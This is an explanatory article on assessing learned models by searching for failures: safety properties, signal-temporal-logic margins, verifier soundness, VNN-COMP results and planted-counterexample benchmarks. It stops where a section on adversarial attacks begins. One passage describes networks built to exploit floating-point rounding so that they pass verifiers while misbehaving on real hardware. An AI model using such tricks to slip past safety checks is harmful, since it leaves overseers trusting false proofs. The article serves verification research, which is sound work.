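# Falsification: assessing the safety of learned models by searching for failures

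## Properties, counterexamples and safety margins

Falsification assesses the safety of machine-learning systems by searching for cases in which they fail. An assessor states a precise requirement, for instance that a car's driving software never lets the car hit a pedestrian, and then runs the software, usually in simulation, under conditions chosen to make it break that requirement. A single failure shows that the requirement does not hold, but a search that finds none is much weaker evidence that it does, and the strength of that evidence depends on how the assessor searched. Engineers apply falsification to image classifiers, neural controllers, driving and flight software, game-playing agents and language models, mostly because these systems are too large, or interact too closely with their surroundings, for anyone to prove them safe.

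### The system and the requirement

A learned model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by a training procedure rather than a programmer. In ordinary software, a reader can usually find the rule behind a behaviour, such as a line of code that compares the altitude with a threshold to decide whether to sound an alarm. The code of a neural network has no such line. It multiplies, adds and applies a few simple functions, and the same code can sort skin lesions or steer a drone, depending on the weights. Someone who has all the weights can compute the output for any one input, but cannot tell just by reading them how the model will behave across all inputs.

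A black-box method only feeds inputs to a system and observes the outputs. A white-box method also uses the internals, such as the weights or the gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each input. Analysts can prove some properties of a small network from its weights, according to Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (cyber-physical systems are software coupled to physical machinery, such as cars and aircraft). Networks with millions or billions of weights are generally too large for that, and Corso and colleagues would treat them as black boxes even when the weights are available. Huang (2022) therefore goes too far for small networks in *Towards Certification of Deep Learning*, a lecture from the University of Liverpool, when he writes that the black-box nature of deep networks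 makes it "impossible to understand why a particular output is produced".

The *system under test* is the learned model or the larger system containing it. The choice matters because most requirements worth having concern the world outside the model. "The test vehicle shall not collide with pedestrians", an example from Corso and colleagues, involves the car and the pedestrians, so the test has to include both. A *disturbance* is anything the searcher may vary in that outside world. The Stanford AI Lab's plain-language companion to the survey lists sensor noise, the behaviour of other road users and the weather. In a case study from JuliaCon's *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems* (2025), two aircraft are on a collision course and the disturbances are errors in what the avoidance software observes. A series of unlucky errors can result in a crash. For an image classifier, the searcher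 varies the image.

A *property* is a precise statement of what the system must never do, for all inputs in a stated set. For example, "The classifier never gives a label other than 'stop sign' to an image that differs from this photograph of a stop sign by at most 1% of full brightness in each pixel" is a property because it specifies both the forbidden event and the images it covers. "The classifier recognises stop signs" is too vague to be a property. A *failure* is a violation of the property, and a *counterexample* is a concrete input or sequence of events on which the violation happens. Falsification is the search for a counterexample, and verification is a proof that the stated set contains none. A verifier is a program that tries to produce such a proof.

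Each try requires a run of the system, so a search has a *search budget*, the number of model runs or simulations it may use. Budgets can be small. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round of a yearly competition among falsification tools, in which one team allowed its tool 100 simulations and others set the limit at 1,500.

All of this assumes that somebody has written the property down. Huang, in *Algorithmic Perspectives on Machine Learning Safety*, a later set of lecture slides, warns that human experts may find it impossible to write a complete specification for a learned system, because its environment is uncertain and the model changes as it learns. A falsifier can only find violations of the properties it is given, so it will not report a behaviour that nobody thought to forbid.

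### "Never" and "eventually"

A finite run can refute some requirements but not others. Leslie Lamport described this distinction informally in 1977, and Alpern and Schneider formalized it in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of executions it permits. A *safety property* excludes some "bad thing". Any execution that violates it does so within finitely many states, and no continuation can undo the violation. For example, if two aircraft collide, no later event can satisfy the requirement that they never collide.

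A *liveness property* requires some "good thing" to happen eventually, such as a program finishing or a taxi reaching its destination. Any finite stretch of execution can be continued in a way that includes the good thing. A taxi that has circled the block for nine hours may still arrive. Because a simulation always stops after a finite time, it can produce a counterexample to a safety property but never, by itself, to a liveness property. Refuting "the taxi eventually arrives" requires an argument about the future, for example that the taxi has entered a loop that nothing will ever break.

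Engineers usually avoid this problem by adding a deadline. One of the formulas in the survey by Corso and colleagues requires a vehicle to come within 10 feet of its goal at some moment in the next 100 seconds. The formula still uses "eventually", but if the vehicle hasn't come that close within 100 seconds, nothing it does later can satisfy the requirement. The requirement is therefore a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, and a 100-second run can refute it. All the requirements in the competition that Khandait and colleagues describe have time bounds.

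Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a program may be required to finish and give the right answer. A finite run can show that the answer is wrong, but not that the program will never finish. Falsification can therefore test part of almost any requirement, and the assessor has to know which part.

### Three tasks

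Corso and colleagues distinguish three things an assessor might want from a search. In the notation used here, x is everything the searcher chooses, whether one input or a sequence of disturbances, and f(x) is the course of events that the simulator produces from it. The property ψ (psi) is the set of permitted courses of events, following Alpern and Schneider. If f(x) ∉ ψ, x causes a failure.

*Falsification* asks for any failure at all:

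find x such that f(x) ∉ ψ.

*Most-likely-failure analysis* needs one more ingredient, the *operating distribution* p(x), which gives the probabilities with which inputs occur in real use. Experts may supply it, or engineers may fit it to recorded data. The task is then to

maximise p(x) over all x such that f(x) ∉ ψ.

*Failure probability estimation* asks how often the system fails when inputs arrive as they do in real use:

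P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}].

The expression 1{...} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false, and E is the average over inputs drawn from p. The average of a quantity that is 1 on failures and 0 elsewhere is the probability of failure.

An answer to one task can be nearly useless for another. Plain falsification ignores p, so it may return a combination of sensor faults that no aircraft will meet in a century of flying. That still refutes the property, provided the stated input set includes such faults, but a regulator learns little about risk from it. The most likely failure is more useful to an engineer deciding what to fix. It still doesn't give the probability of failure, because a system can have a vast number of individually improbable failures that together make it unfit for use, or one fairly plausible failure and otherwise safe behaviour. Corso and colleagues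 consider the probability itself important for acceptance and certification, and estimating it when failures are rare requires its own sampling methods. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook on testing autonomous systems by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers both falsification and failure probability estimation.

### Where the word comes from

The idea is best known from the philosophy of science. Karl Popper's *Logik der Forschung* appeared in 1935, and in English as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* in 1959. Popper's argument rests on the asymmetry between verifying a universal claim and falsifying it. In the example given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, no number of white swans can conclusively verify "all swans are white", but one black swan shows it to be false. A safety property has the same logical form, because it claims that the bad thing does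 not happen for any input in the set.

An engineer testing a safety property has one advantage over a scientist testing a law of nature. The law covers cases that nobody will ever be able to inspect, whereas the engineer specifies the property's input set, and for some systems a proof over the entire set is feasible. But a failure in simulation may reflect a mistake in the simulator, just as a failed prediction may reflect a mistaken background assumption instead of a false theory.

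Edsger Dijkstra applied the asymmetry to software in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), concluding that testing can be used to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". Dijkstra's example is a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, would take more than 10,000 years. Any feasible test therefore covers a negligible fraction of the pairs and may miss whole classes of critical cases.

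In the surrounding argument, which people repeat less often, Dijkstra concluded that no one can convincingly demonstrate a mechanism's correctness while treating it as a black box, so programmers must give their programs a structure that a proof can use. People can inspect a trained network's weights, but training does not give the network such a structure.

The term "falsification" acquired its present technical sense in control engineering. A hybrid system combines continuous motion with discrete switches of mode, as when a gearbox changes gear or an aircraft begins an avoidance manoeuvre. Plaku, Kavraki and Vardi (2009), in *Hybrid Systems*, recall that the safety of such systems is decidable only for simple kinds of continuous dynamics, and that the best complete algorithms of the time could generally cope with no more than six dimensions. They described their field's response as a shift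 "from verification to falsification", which gave up the ability to declare a system safe in order to handle systems that no proof method could. Their own search program worked on a robotic system with more than a million modes.

Falsification of this kind now has its own tools and benchmarks. Eight tools entered the 2026 competition, and the benchmarks include a neural network that holds a levitating magnet in position and a recurrent network that regulates a steam condenser. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2026), from Lydia Kavraki's laboratory, where the 2009 work originated, also reports experiments on a learned system, an obstacle-avoiding car with a neural-network controller. A learned model can also do the searching. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak had a language model propose the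 inputs, and it needed fewer simulations on average than the existing tools on 14 of 21 benchmark requirements.

Researchers who study neural networks for their own sake use the word "falsification" more loosely. Huang's Liverpool lectures define it as finding evidence of weaknesses in a trained model, or even in a training process, with no mention of a formal rule about behaviour over time. They list adversarial attack, testing, Monte Carlo sampling and genetic algorithms as popular techniques. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, however, keeps the control engineers' usage, in which falsification starts from a hand-written temporal specification and mostly serves to test whole systems. The two usages are closer than they look, because an adversarial attack on a classifier also searches for an input that violates a property. That property, that a tiny change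 to the image must not change the label, is so familiar that researchers don't usually write it in logic.

### Turning a rule into a number

If each run returns only "pass" or "fail", a search has no guidance until it finds a failure, which may take impractically long when failures are rare. The usual remedy is a *safety margin*, a number that is positive when the property holds and zero or negative when it does not. The search can then look for disturbances that lower this number, which makes falsification a minimisation problem. Control engineers call the number the "robustness" of a run, but machine-learning researchers use that word for a model's resistance to small changes in its input.

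For a simple property, the margin is easy to choose. For collision avoidance, it can be the miss distance, which is the gap at closest approach. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give the example of a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 during the first 20 seconds. The margin is 120 minus the highest speed in that window. In one run, the car starts at full throttle, later eases off, and peaks at 119.6 inside the window, which gives a margin of about 0.4. It passes 120 shortly afterwards, which the property permits. With full throttle throughout, the car reaches 120.2 at the twentieth second, so the margin is about −0.2 and the run is a counterexample. A pass-or-fail test would give the first run the same result as a run in which the car stays parked, even though the parked car's margin is 120.

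More complicated rules need a systematic translation, and *signal temporal logic* provides one. It is a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Its formulas start from comparisons such as "speed is at most 120" and combine them with "not", "and", "or", "always" and "eventually". Each way of combining formulas has a matching operation on margins:

| Part of the rule | Its margin |
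|---|---|
| a comparison, g ≥ 0 | the value of g |
| not A | minus the margin of A |
| A and B | the smaller of the two margins |
| A or B | the larger of the two margins |
| always A, over a stretch of time | the smallest margin of A in that stretch |
| eventually A, within a stretch of time | the largest margin of A in that stretch |

In the table, the margin of "A and B" is the smaller of the two margins because the property fails if either part fails. "Always A" is an "and" over every moment, so its margin is the smallest margin A reaches at any time.

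Corso and colleagues give a rule from aviation that exercises most of the table. Two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time; pilots and regulators know the forbidden event as a near mid-air collision. Write dh for the horizontal separation and dv for the vertical. The comparison "dh is less than 500" has margin 500 − dh, and "dv is less than 100" has margin 100 − dv. Joining them with "and" gives the smaller of the two. The rule forbids this combination, so "not" reverses the sign, and minus the smaller of 500 − dh and 100 − dv is the larger of dh − 500 and dv − 100. "Always" then takes the minimum over time:

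margin = minimum over time of max(dh − 500, dv − 100).

Suppose a simulation records three readings of (dh, dv), in feet: (900, 40), (520, 90) and (600, 300). The two terms are 400 and −60 at the first reading, 20 and −10 at the second, and 100 and 200 at the third. The larger terms are therefore 400, 20 and 200, and the smallest of these, 20, is the margin of the whole run. The aircraft came closest to breaking the rule at the second reading, when they were too close in height and their horizontal distance was only 20 feet above the minimum.

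Conventions differ on whether a margin of exactly zero counts as a violation. Counting it is the cautious choice, since it treats aircraft exactly at the limit as too close. The minimum also covers only recorded readings. The models in the 2026 competition use a sample step of 0.01 seconds, in which two aircraft closing at 1,000 feet per second move 10 feet closer. With a reading only every second, the same pair could violate the rule and separate again between readings, and the minimum would miss the violation.

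### When one unit drowns another

The translation can mislead a search because it compares numbers that may be unrelated. Suppose the two aircraft are 2,000 feet apart horizontally and 1,000 feet apart vertically. The terms are 1,500 and 900, so the margin is 1,500. Now a disturbance makes one aircraft descend until the two are only 90 feet apart vertically. They are much closer to a collision, but the terms are now 1,500 and −10, so the margin is still 1,500. A search guided by the margin would therefore not favour the disturbance that caused the descent.

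Both terms here are in feet, so the problem comes more from their typical sizes than from their units. Mixed units make it worse. For example, a rule might require a car's speed to stay below 120 *and* its engine speed below 4,750 revolutions per minute. At a speed of 110 and an engine speed of 4,700, the terms are 10 and 50, and "and" takes the smaller, 10. The search would then work on the car's speed, which is 8% below its limit, and neglect the engine speed, which is only about 1% below its limit and so closer to breaking the rule.

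Dividing each term by its own limit helps in both cases. For the aircraft, the terms become (dh − 500)/500 and (dv − 100)/100, and the descent now lowers the margin from 9 to 3. More generally, one can rescale every signal by its range, though Corso and colleagues point out that the range may not be known before the tests begin. They also describe a 2019 method by Zhang and colleagues that avoids a common scale. It computes a separate margin for each signal and chooses which one to lower next with a bandit algorithm, which favours options that have worked well so far.

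This rescaling does not change the sign of the margin, so it cannot turn a safe run into a failure or the reverse. It does change which runs a search tries, and therefore the chance of finding a failure within the budget. A margin of 20 describes one run under one choice of scale, so it would be a mistake to rank two systems by such margins without checking that the scales agree.

### A network with two neurons

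A network small enough to work out by hand makes it possible to check what each search method finds against the right answer. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, so the input set is a square. Its single output h serves directly as the safety margin:

h = c − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Each ReLU term is one neuron, which multiplies its inputs by weights (here 1 and 1 for one neuron, 1 and −1 for the other), adds the results, and applies ReLU to the sum. Large networks have many more of the same parts. The weights in this network are set by hand, and the constant c is left open so that the network can be made safe or unsafe. The property is that h stays above zero everywhere in the square.

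Where x₁ > |x₂|, both neurons are active, x₂ cancels, and h = c − 2x₁. This is lowest along the entire right-hand edge of the square, where x₁ = 1 and h = c − 2. Where only one neuron is active, h = c − (x₁ + |x₂|), which is also at least c − 2. On the left, where both sums are negative, both neurons output zero and h = c. The lowest margin in the square is therefore c − 2, and the property holds exactly when c > 2.

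When c = 1.9, each of the three tasks has a definite answer. The input (1, 0) gives h = −0.1, so it is a counterexample and completes the falsification task. If the operating distribution is a symmetric bell shape centred on (0, 0), the most likely failure is the one nearest the centre, (0.95, 0), where the margin is zero. If all inputs in the square are equally likely, the failure probability is the share of the square in which h is zero or less, about 2.6%. When c = 2.1, the lowest margin is 0.1, so no search will find a counterexample, however large its budget.

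## Searching for a counterexample and proving there is none

One run at (1, 0) shows that the two-neuron network is unsafe with c = 1.9. Proving that it is safe with c = 2.1 took an argument about every region of the square, because no finite set of runs can cover its infinitely many inputs.

The two claims also require different amounts of trust. Someone who receives a counterexample can check it by running the network on it, even if the search program was full of bugs and found the input by luck. Occasionally the failure does not recur on different hardware, because of rounding. Someone who is told that the property holds has to trust the verifier, unless it writes out a proof that an independent program can check. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a report on a yearly competition among verifiers, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026)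 name such proofs as a long-term goal, but the competition does not yet require them.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier can return "holds", "violated" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as *sound* if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "holds", and *complete* if it returns "holds" whenever the property holds.

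Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve without the other. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound but not complete. A program that tries ten random inputs and returns "holds" unless one of them fails is complete, since it cannot find a failure that doesn't exist, but it is not sound. Some authors use "complete" more strictly. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) reserves the term for verifiers that either prove the property or produce a counterexample.

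Soundness matters more than completeness in a safety assessment, because an unsound verifier can return "holds" for a dangerous system, while an incomplete one wastes effort by sometimes returning "unknown" for a safe system. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), developers of verifiers for large networks usually keep soundness and give up completeness because insisting on both takes too long.

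SobolBox, a search tool from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar and a regular entrant in the competition, can answer "holds" without a proof. It samples the network's outputs, uses an optimiser to push the most extreme ones further, and returns "holds" if the resulting range contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". In the 2025 round, SobolBox produced 55 of the 62 results that the organisers marked as incorrect (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

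### How hard the problem is

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Whether some input to a ReLU network violates a given property is such a question, and the counterexample is the certificate. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the problem is NP-complete even for simple properties, which means that a computer can quickly translate any question in NP into a question of this kind.

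A verifier that could always settle whether a ReLU network's output stays above zero could solve any 3-SAT problem. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for each variable satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "p or q or not r". To encode this as a network, let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For true-or-false inputs, the neuron ReLU(r − p − q) outputs 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero when x is exactly 0 or 1 and positive in between, so it penalises values that are neither true nor false. Let h be the sum of one such neuron for each clause and one such penalty for each variable. Then h reaches zero if some assignment satisfies every clause, and otherwise stays above zero for all inputs in this range.

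If P and NP differ, which is still an open question, NP-completeness means that no algorithm can settle all such properties in time polynomial in the size of the network. The time need not be exponential, because some running times grow faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. NP-completeness also concerns only the worst case. Katz and colleagues expected their own verifier to perform poorly in the worst case but found its performance in practice "quite reasonable".

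### Bounds and splitting

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to reason about many inputs at once. The verifier passes a range of values through the network instead of a single value, and at each step computes a range that contains every possible result.

For the two-neuron network with c = 3.5, the margin is h = 3.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, and each neuron's output lies between 0 and 2. Therefore h ≥ 3.5 − 2 − 2 = −0.5. This bound doesn't show whether a counterexample exists, because the margin might be as low as −0.5 or the bound might be loose.

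The bound is loose, because the true minimum is 1.5. The first neuron outputs 2 only at the corner (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1), but interval arithmetic bounds them separately, as if both could reach 2 at the same input. Splitting the square at x₂ = 0 halves the error. In the upper half, x₂ lies between 0 and 1, so x₁ + x₂ is still at most 2 but x₁ − x₂ is at most 1. The bound is now 3.5 − 2 − 1 = 0.5. By symmetry, the lower half also gives 0.5. Every input lies in one of the halves, so this proves that h never falls below 0.5.

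The cost of such a proof depends on how nearly the system fails. If the verifier cuts the square into horizontal strips of height w, interval arithmetic gives a bound of c − 2 − w in every strip. That is positive only if w is smaller than the true minimum, c − 2. With repeated halving, the numbers come out as follows:

| c | True lowest margin | Interval bound on the whole square | Strips needed for a proof |
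|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 8 |
| 2.1 | 0.1 | −1.9 | 32 |
| 1.9 | −0.1 | −2.1 | no number is enough |

The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Cutting each of five inputs into 32 parts produces about 34 million boxes, and a small colour image has 3,072 inputs.

Verifiers can instead split on the neurons. Once a verifier has fixed which ReLUs are active and which output zero, the network is a linear function. The two-neuron network has four combinations of active and inactive ReLUs and, as calculated earlier, h is at least c − 2 in each. Checking these four cases is therefore enough to prove the property for every c above 2, however small the margin.

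The drawback, as Katz and colleagues point out, is that n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations. Their test networks came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and had 300 ReLUs each, which allows about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Their program, Reluplex, avoids checking most of them. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities, by letting a candidate solution temporarily break the ReLU rule and then repairing it. It splits on a neuron only when repairs don't fix the violation, and many neurons never need splitting. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove, for example, that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons.

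Better bounds reduce the need to split. *Linear bound propagation* writes each neuron's bound as a formula in the inputs, so that related terms can cancel. For a sum s between −2 and 2, ReLU(s) never exceeds (s + 2)/2, the straight line joining its values at the two ends. Adding this bound for both neurons gives (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2. The x₂ terms cancel, and the total is at most 3. With c = 3.5, this proves h ≥ 0.5 on the whole square without splitting it. The leading verifiers combine linear bounds with *branch and bound*: they compute a bound, split any piece where it is inconclusive, and repeat.

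### Attack first, then prove

With c = 1.5, the network is unsafe, but bounds alone never prove it. The interval bound is −2.5 on the square and −1.5 on each half, and it rises towards −0.5 as the strips get thinner. It is negative at every stage, as it could also be if the network were safe and the bound loose. Running the network once at (1, 0) gives h = −0.5, which proves that it is unsafe.

Verifiers therefore often start with an attack that takes little compute (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024, *SoundnessBench*). Usually this is a gradient attack, which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that lowers the margin. If it succeeds, the verifier can stop without attempting the proof, which takes more compute. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, simulates a fixed number of inputs, then tries a rough bound, and computes more exact ones only if the rough bound fails.

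In the 2026 competition, simple methods came much closer to the winner at finding counterexamples than at proving there were none. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that runs a gradient attack and then linear bound propagation without any splitting. The attack found 1,007 violations, 85% of the winner's 1,182, but the bounds gave only 544 proofs, 27% of the winner's 1,982. The comparison is a little unfair to SuperSimple because it ran without a graphics processor.

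### The competition

In VNN-COMP, a problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown", and loses 150 points for an incorrect result. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the guess has more than a 15 in 16 chance of being right.

The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, Kaulen and colleagues require the tool that reports a violation to supply an input as proof, and the organisers run the network on it. If the input violates the property, the tools that returned "holds" were wrong. Otherwise, their answers stand.

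The 2025 winner was α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. In the main track, it found violations of 1,082 properties and proved 1,493. It won again in 2026, solving 94% of 3,373 problems (1,182 violated and 1,982 proved) with one incorrect result. The main track had grown from 16 to 24 benchmarks, so the higher totals do not by themselves measure progress. Vibecheck came second in 2026, solving 3,108 problems with no incorrect results. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

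The evidence is stronger for the violations than for the proofs. The organisers could run an input to check each of the 1,082 violations in 2025, but for each of the 1,493 proofs they had only the tool's answer and the fact that no other tool had refuted it. A wrong "holds" goes unnoticed if every other tool also misses the counterexample.

Zhou and colleagues describe a benchmark from the 2023 round that used small vision transformers, a type of image network. No entrant found a counterexample in it, and the verifier Marabou returned "holds" on every problem. The organisers later traced these answers to an issue with an external solver that Marabou relied on, so they were not proofs.

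### Planted counterexamples

SoundnessBench responds to this weakness. Zhou and colleagues trained networks with known counterexamples, hidden well enough that the attack a verifier runs first would not find them. Any verifier that returns "holds" on such a network has a bug.

They used small networks and random data, with 10 to 75 input numbers and two possible labels. For each of 26 networks, they chose ten inputs and placed a counterexample near the edge of the permitted region around each. The training had two opposing goals, which were to make the network narrowly wrong at the planted points and right wherever an attack searched. The errors had to be narrow because a large one would create a slope for an attack to follow. To keep the network resistant to old attacks as it learned to resist new ones, they trained it on the attacks from the last 300 rounds together.

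Zhou and colleagues then tried to find the planted points with much stronger attacks, including one with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps from each. They discarded every counterexample that an attack found, which left 206 of 260. In the two networks they examined more closely, the planted points lay on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network classified correctly.

α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou, three well-known verifiers, returned "holds" on networks with planted counterexamples. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou did not, but they could not handle the vision transformers, where the 2023 version made most of its errors. Zhou and colleagues traced the errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to auto_LiRPA, a library that both use to compute bounds. Some image networks average the values in a small window and then move the window along. The library computed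 bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, so when the window moved by a different distance, the library returned wrong bounds without warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

The competition cross-checks verifiers against each other, but α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made the same mistake because they share a library. Agreement between two verifiers that a property holds may therefore not be independent confirmation. Planted counterexamples avoid this problem because the correct answer is known in advance. The answer is also known for networks built from logic puzzles, as in the 3-SAT construction above. The competition includes 100 of these, half with a counterexample and half without.

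All of this is falsification applied to the verifiers themselves, so a verifier that passes SoundnessBench may still have bugs.

### Exact arithmetic and real computers

Even a verifier without bugs usually proves properties of an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so they round the result of each step.

The two-neuron network shows how this can invalidate a proof. With c = 2.00000001, the lowest margin is 0.00000001, so the property holds, and checking four cases proves it. But standard 32-bit numbers near 2 are about 0.0000002 apart, so the computer stores c as exactly 2. The margin at (1, 0) is then zero, which counts as a failure.

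Jia and Rinard found failures caused by rounding errors in image classifiers that a verifier had certified as robust. They started with a photograph and lowered its brightness until the verifier would only just certify that small changes could not alter its label. They used the verifier to find the image within the permitted changes that had the smallest margin. They then added random changes of around 0.0000002 to its pixels until rounding errors made the running network assign the wrong label. Different implementations of the same network needed different images because they round differently.

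Because these failures occur where the margin is almost zero, proving a comfortable margin instead of a bare positive one helps with ordinary rounding. Szász and colleagues showed that it does not help against someone who builds the network to deceive. They used the fact that 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, computed from left to right, equals 1 in 64-bit arithmetic and 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. A neuron that computes this sum therefore has a different output in each arithmetic, and the rest of the network can amplify that difference into any behaviour the attacker wants. One of their digit classifiers was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic.

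Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, some in several configurations, on networks designed to react to details of floating-point arithmetic. Every verifier missed both the network that reacts to precision and the one that reacts to the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which can vary from run to run on a parallel processor. Szász and colleagues conclude that a verifier has to take account of the computer on which the network will run. If that computer always adds in the same order, a verifier that follows the same order with the same rounding can give a sound result. Jia and Rinard suggest using networks that compute with whole numbers, which avoids floating-point error.

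### The size of network that verifiers can handle

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a proof is. The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million weights, but some of the properties to be proved allow only one pixel to vary. Another benchmark has networks with up to 68 million weights but only five inputs. The competition's vision transformers have around 70,000 weights and 3,072 inputs, and their designers made them unusually shallow and narrow so that verifiers could handle them. VGG-16 accounts for only 18 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, so the winner's 94% is weak evidence of how well it handles networks of that size.

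A benchmark that Kaulen contributed in 2026 gives a better idea of the limits. He trained six image classifiers with a method that makes networks easier to verify, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 (about 5%) ran out of time, and for one network the rate was 14%. The training method also lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the networks certified for the larger of two permitted changes (8/255 of full brightness per pixel) labelled only about 57% of the unaltered images correctly. The verifier could prove the label both correct and stable for about 35% of the images.

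For language models, proofs cover only parts of the computation. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certified bounds on the attention of individual layers in GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights. Attention is how such a model weighs earlier words against each other. A bound on how one layer does this for inputs close to a given text is much weaker than a proof that the model never gives dangerous advice.

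Proving that there is no counterexample is difficult partly because there are so many possible inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. A sound black-box verifier may have to try every one, because any text it skips could be the one that fails. A proof therefore needs an input set with some structure, such as all texts that match a certain pattern, and a method that can analyze the pattern as a whole.

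### The debate over guarantees

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers of high-stakes AI systems should still aim for proofs. In their proposal, a *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out. Their argument resembles Dijkstra's: tests cover only what the testers try, and a highly capable system may meet situations that no tester thought of, where a single failure could be catastrophic.

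The main objection is that, for large models in open environments, nobody can state precisely enough what to prove. Nobody has a formula for "harm" or an accurate mathematical model of a city street, let alone of everyone who might talk to a chatbot. Huang's warning that experts may be unable to write a complete specification applies here.

The competition's safeNLP benchmark includes small classifiers that detect when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Ideally, a verifier would prove that a classifier recognises every way of asking this, but "every way" has no mathematical definition. The designers instead generated variations of each question and used a language model to convert them into lists of 30 numbers. Verifiers then check every point in the smallest box that contains those lists. A proof covers the whole box, including points that correspond to no sentence, but a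 new way of asking the question may fall outside it. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that does the conversion.

The other benchmark concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. Its designers could not specify the set of all possible runway images, so they used a second network that generates images from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two for other variations in the scene. This generator is a small world model. A proof about the combined network applies only to images the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover a wet runway at dusk if the generator never produces one.

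Supporters of guarantees reply that a specification can be useful without being complete. The ACAS Xu proofs rule out particular wrong instructions, even though they do not establish that the aircraft is safe in every respect. Supporters also argue that a world model need not be exact. It can allow for a range of possible behaviour, so that the proof holds as long as reality stays within that range, and a monitor can switch to a safe fallback if it detects signs that reality has left it. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to take over much of the labour. Vibecheck's second place supports this expectation for building verifiers, but a better verifier does not make it any clearer what to specify.

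Supporters can also apply the proof to something smaller than the model. A large, unverified model could propose actions while a simple safety check blocks any that would take the system out of a set of safe states. The proof then only has to show that the system can always stay in the safe set once it is there. The competition's cersyve benchmark contains problems of this kind. Its networks have at most a few thousand weights, and the systems they control have two to six state variables. That many variables can describe a simple vehicle or robot, but no one has a comparable list for a conversation.

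Much of the objection applies to falsification too. A search also needs a property to test, and a search in simulation relies on the simulator as its world model. But a counterexample is a specific event that engineers can try on the real system, so they may discover that it doesn't happen and that the simulator is wrong. A proof gives them no such event to try, so an error in its world model can remain hidden until the system fails in use. Proof is therefore better suited to a small controller whose inputs and surroundings engineers can describe well, while search is the main option for systems too large or too open-ended to model.

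## Adversarial attacks: following the gradient to a failure

The gradient attacks that verifiers run before attempting a proof come from research on *adversarial examples*. An adversarial example is an input that the model labels wrongly, even though it differs very slightly from one the model labels correctly. It is a counterexample to a property like the earlier one for the stop sign, that no image within a certain distance of the photograph gets a different label. That distance is the *perturbation budget*, written ε (epsilon), and it is separate from the search budget.

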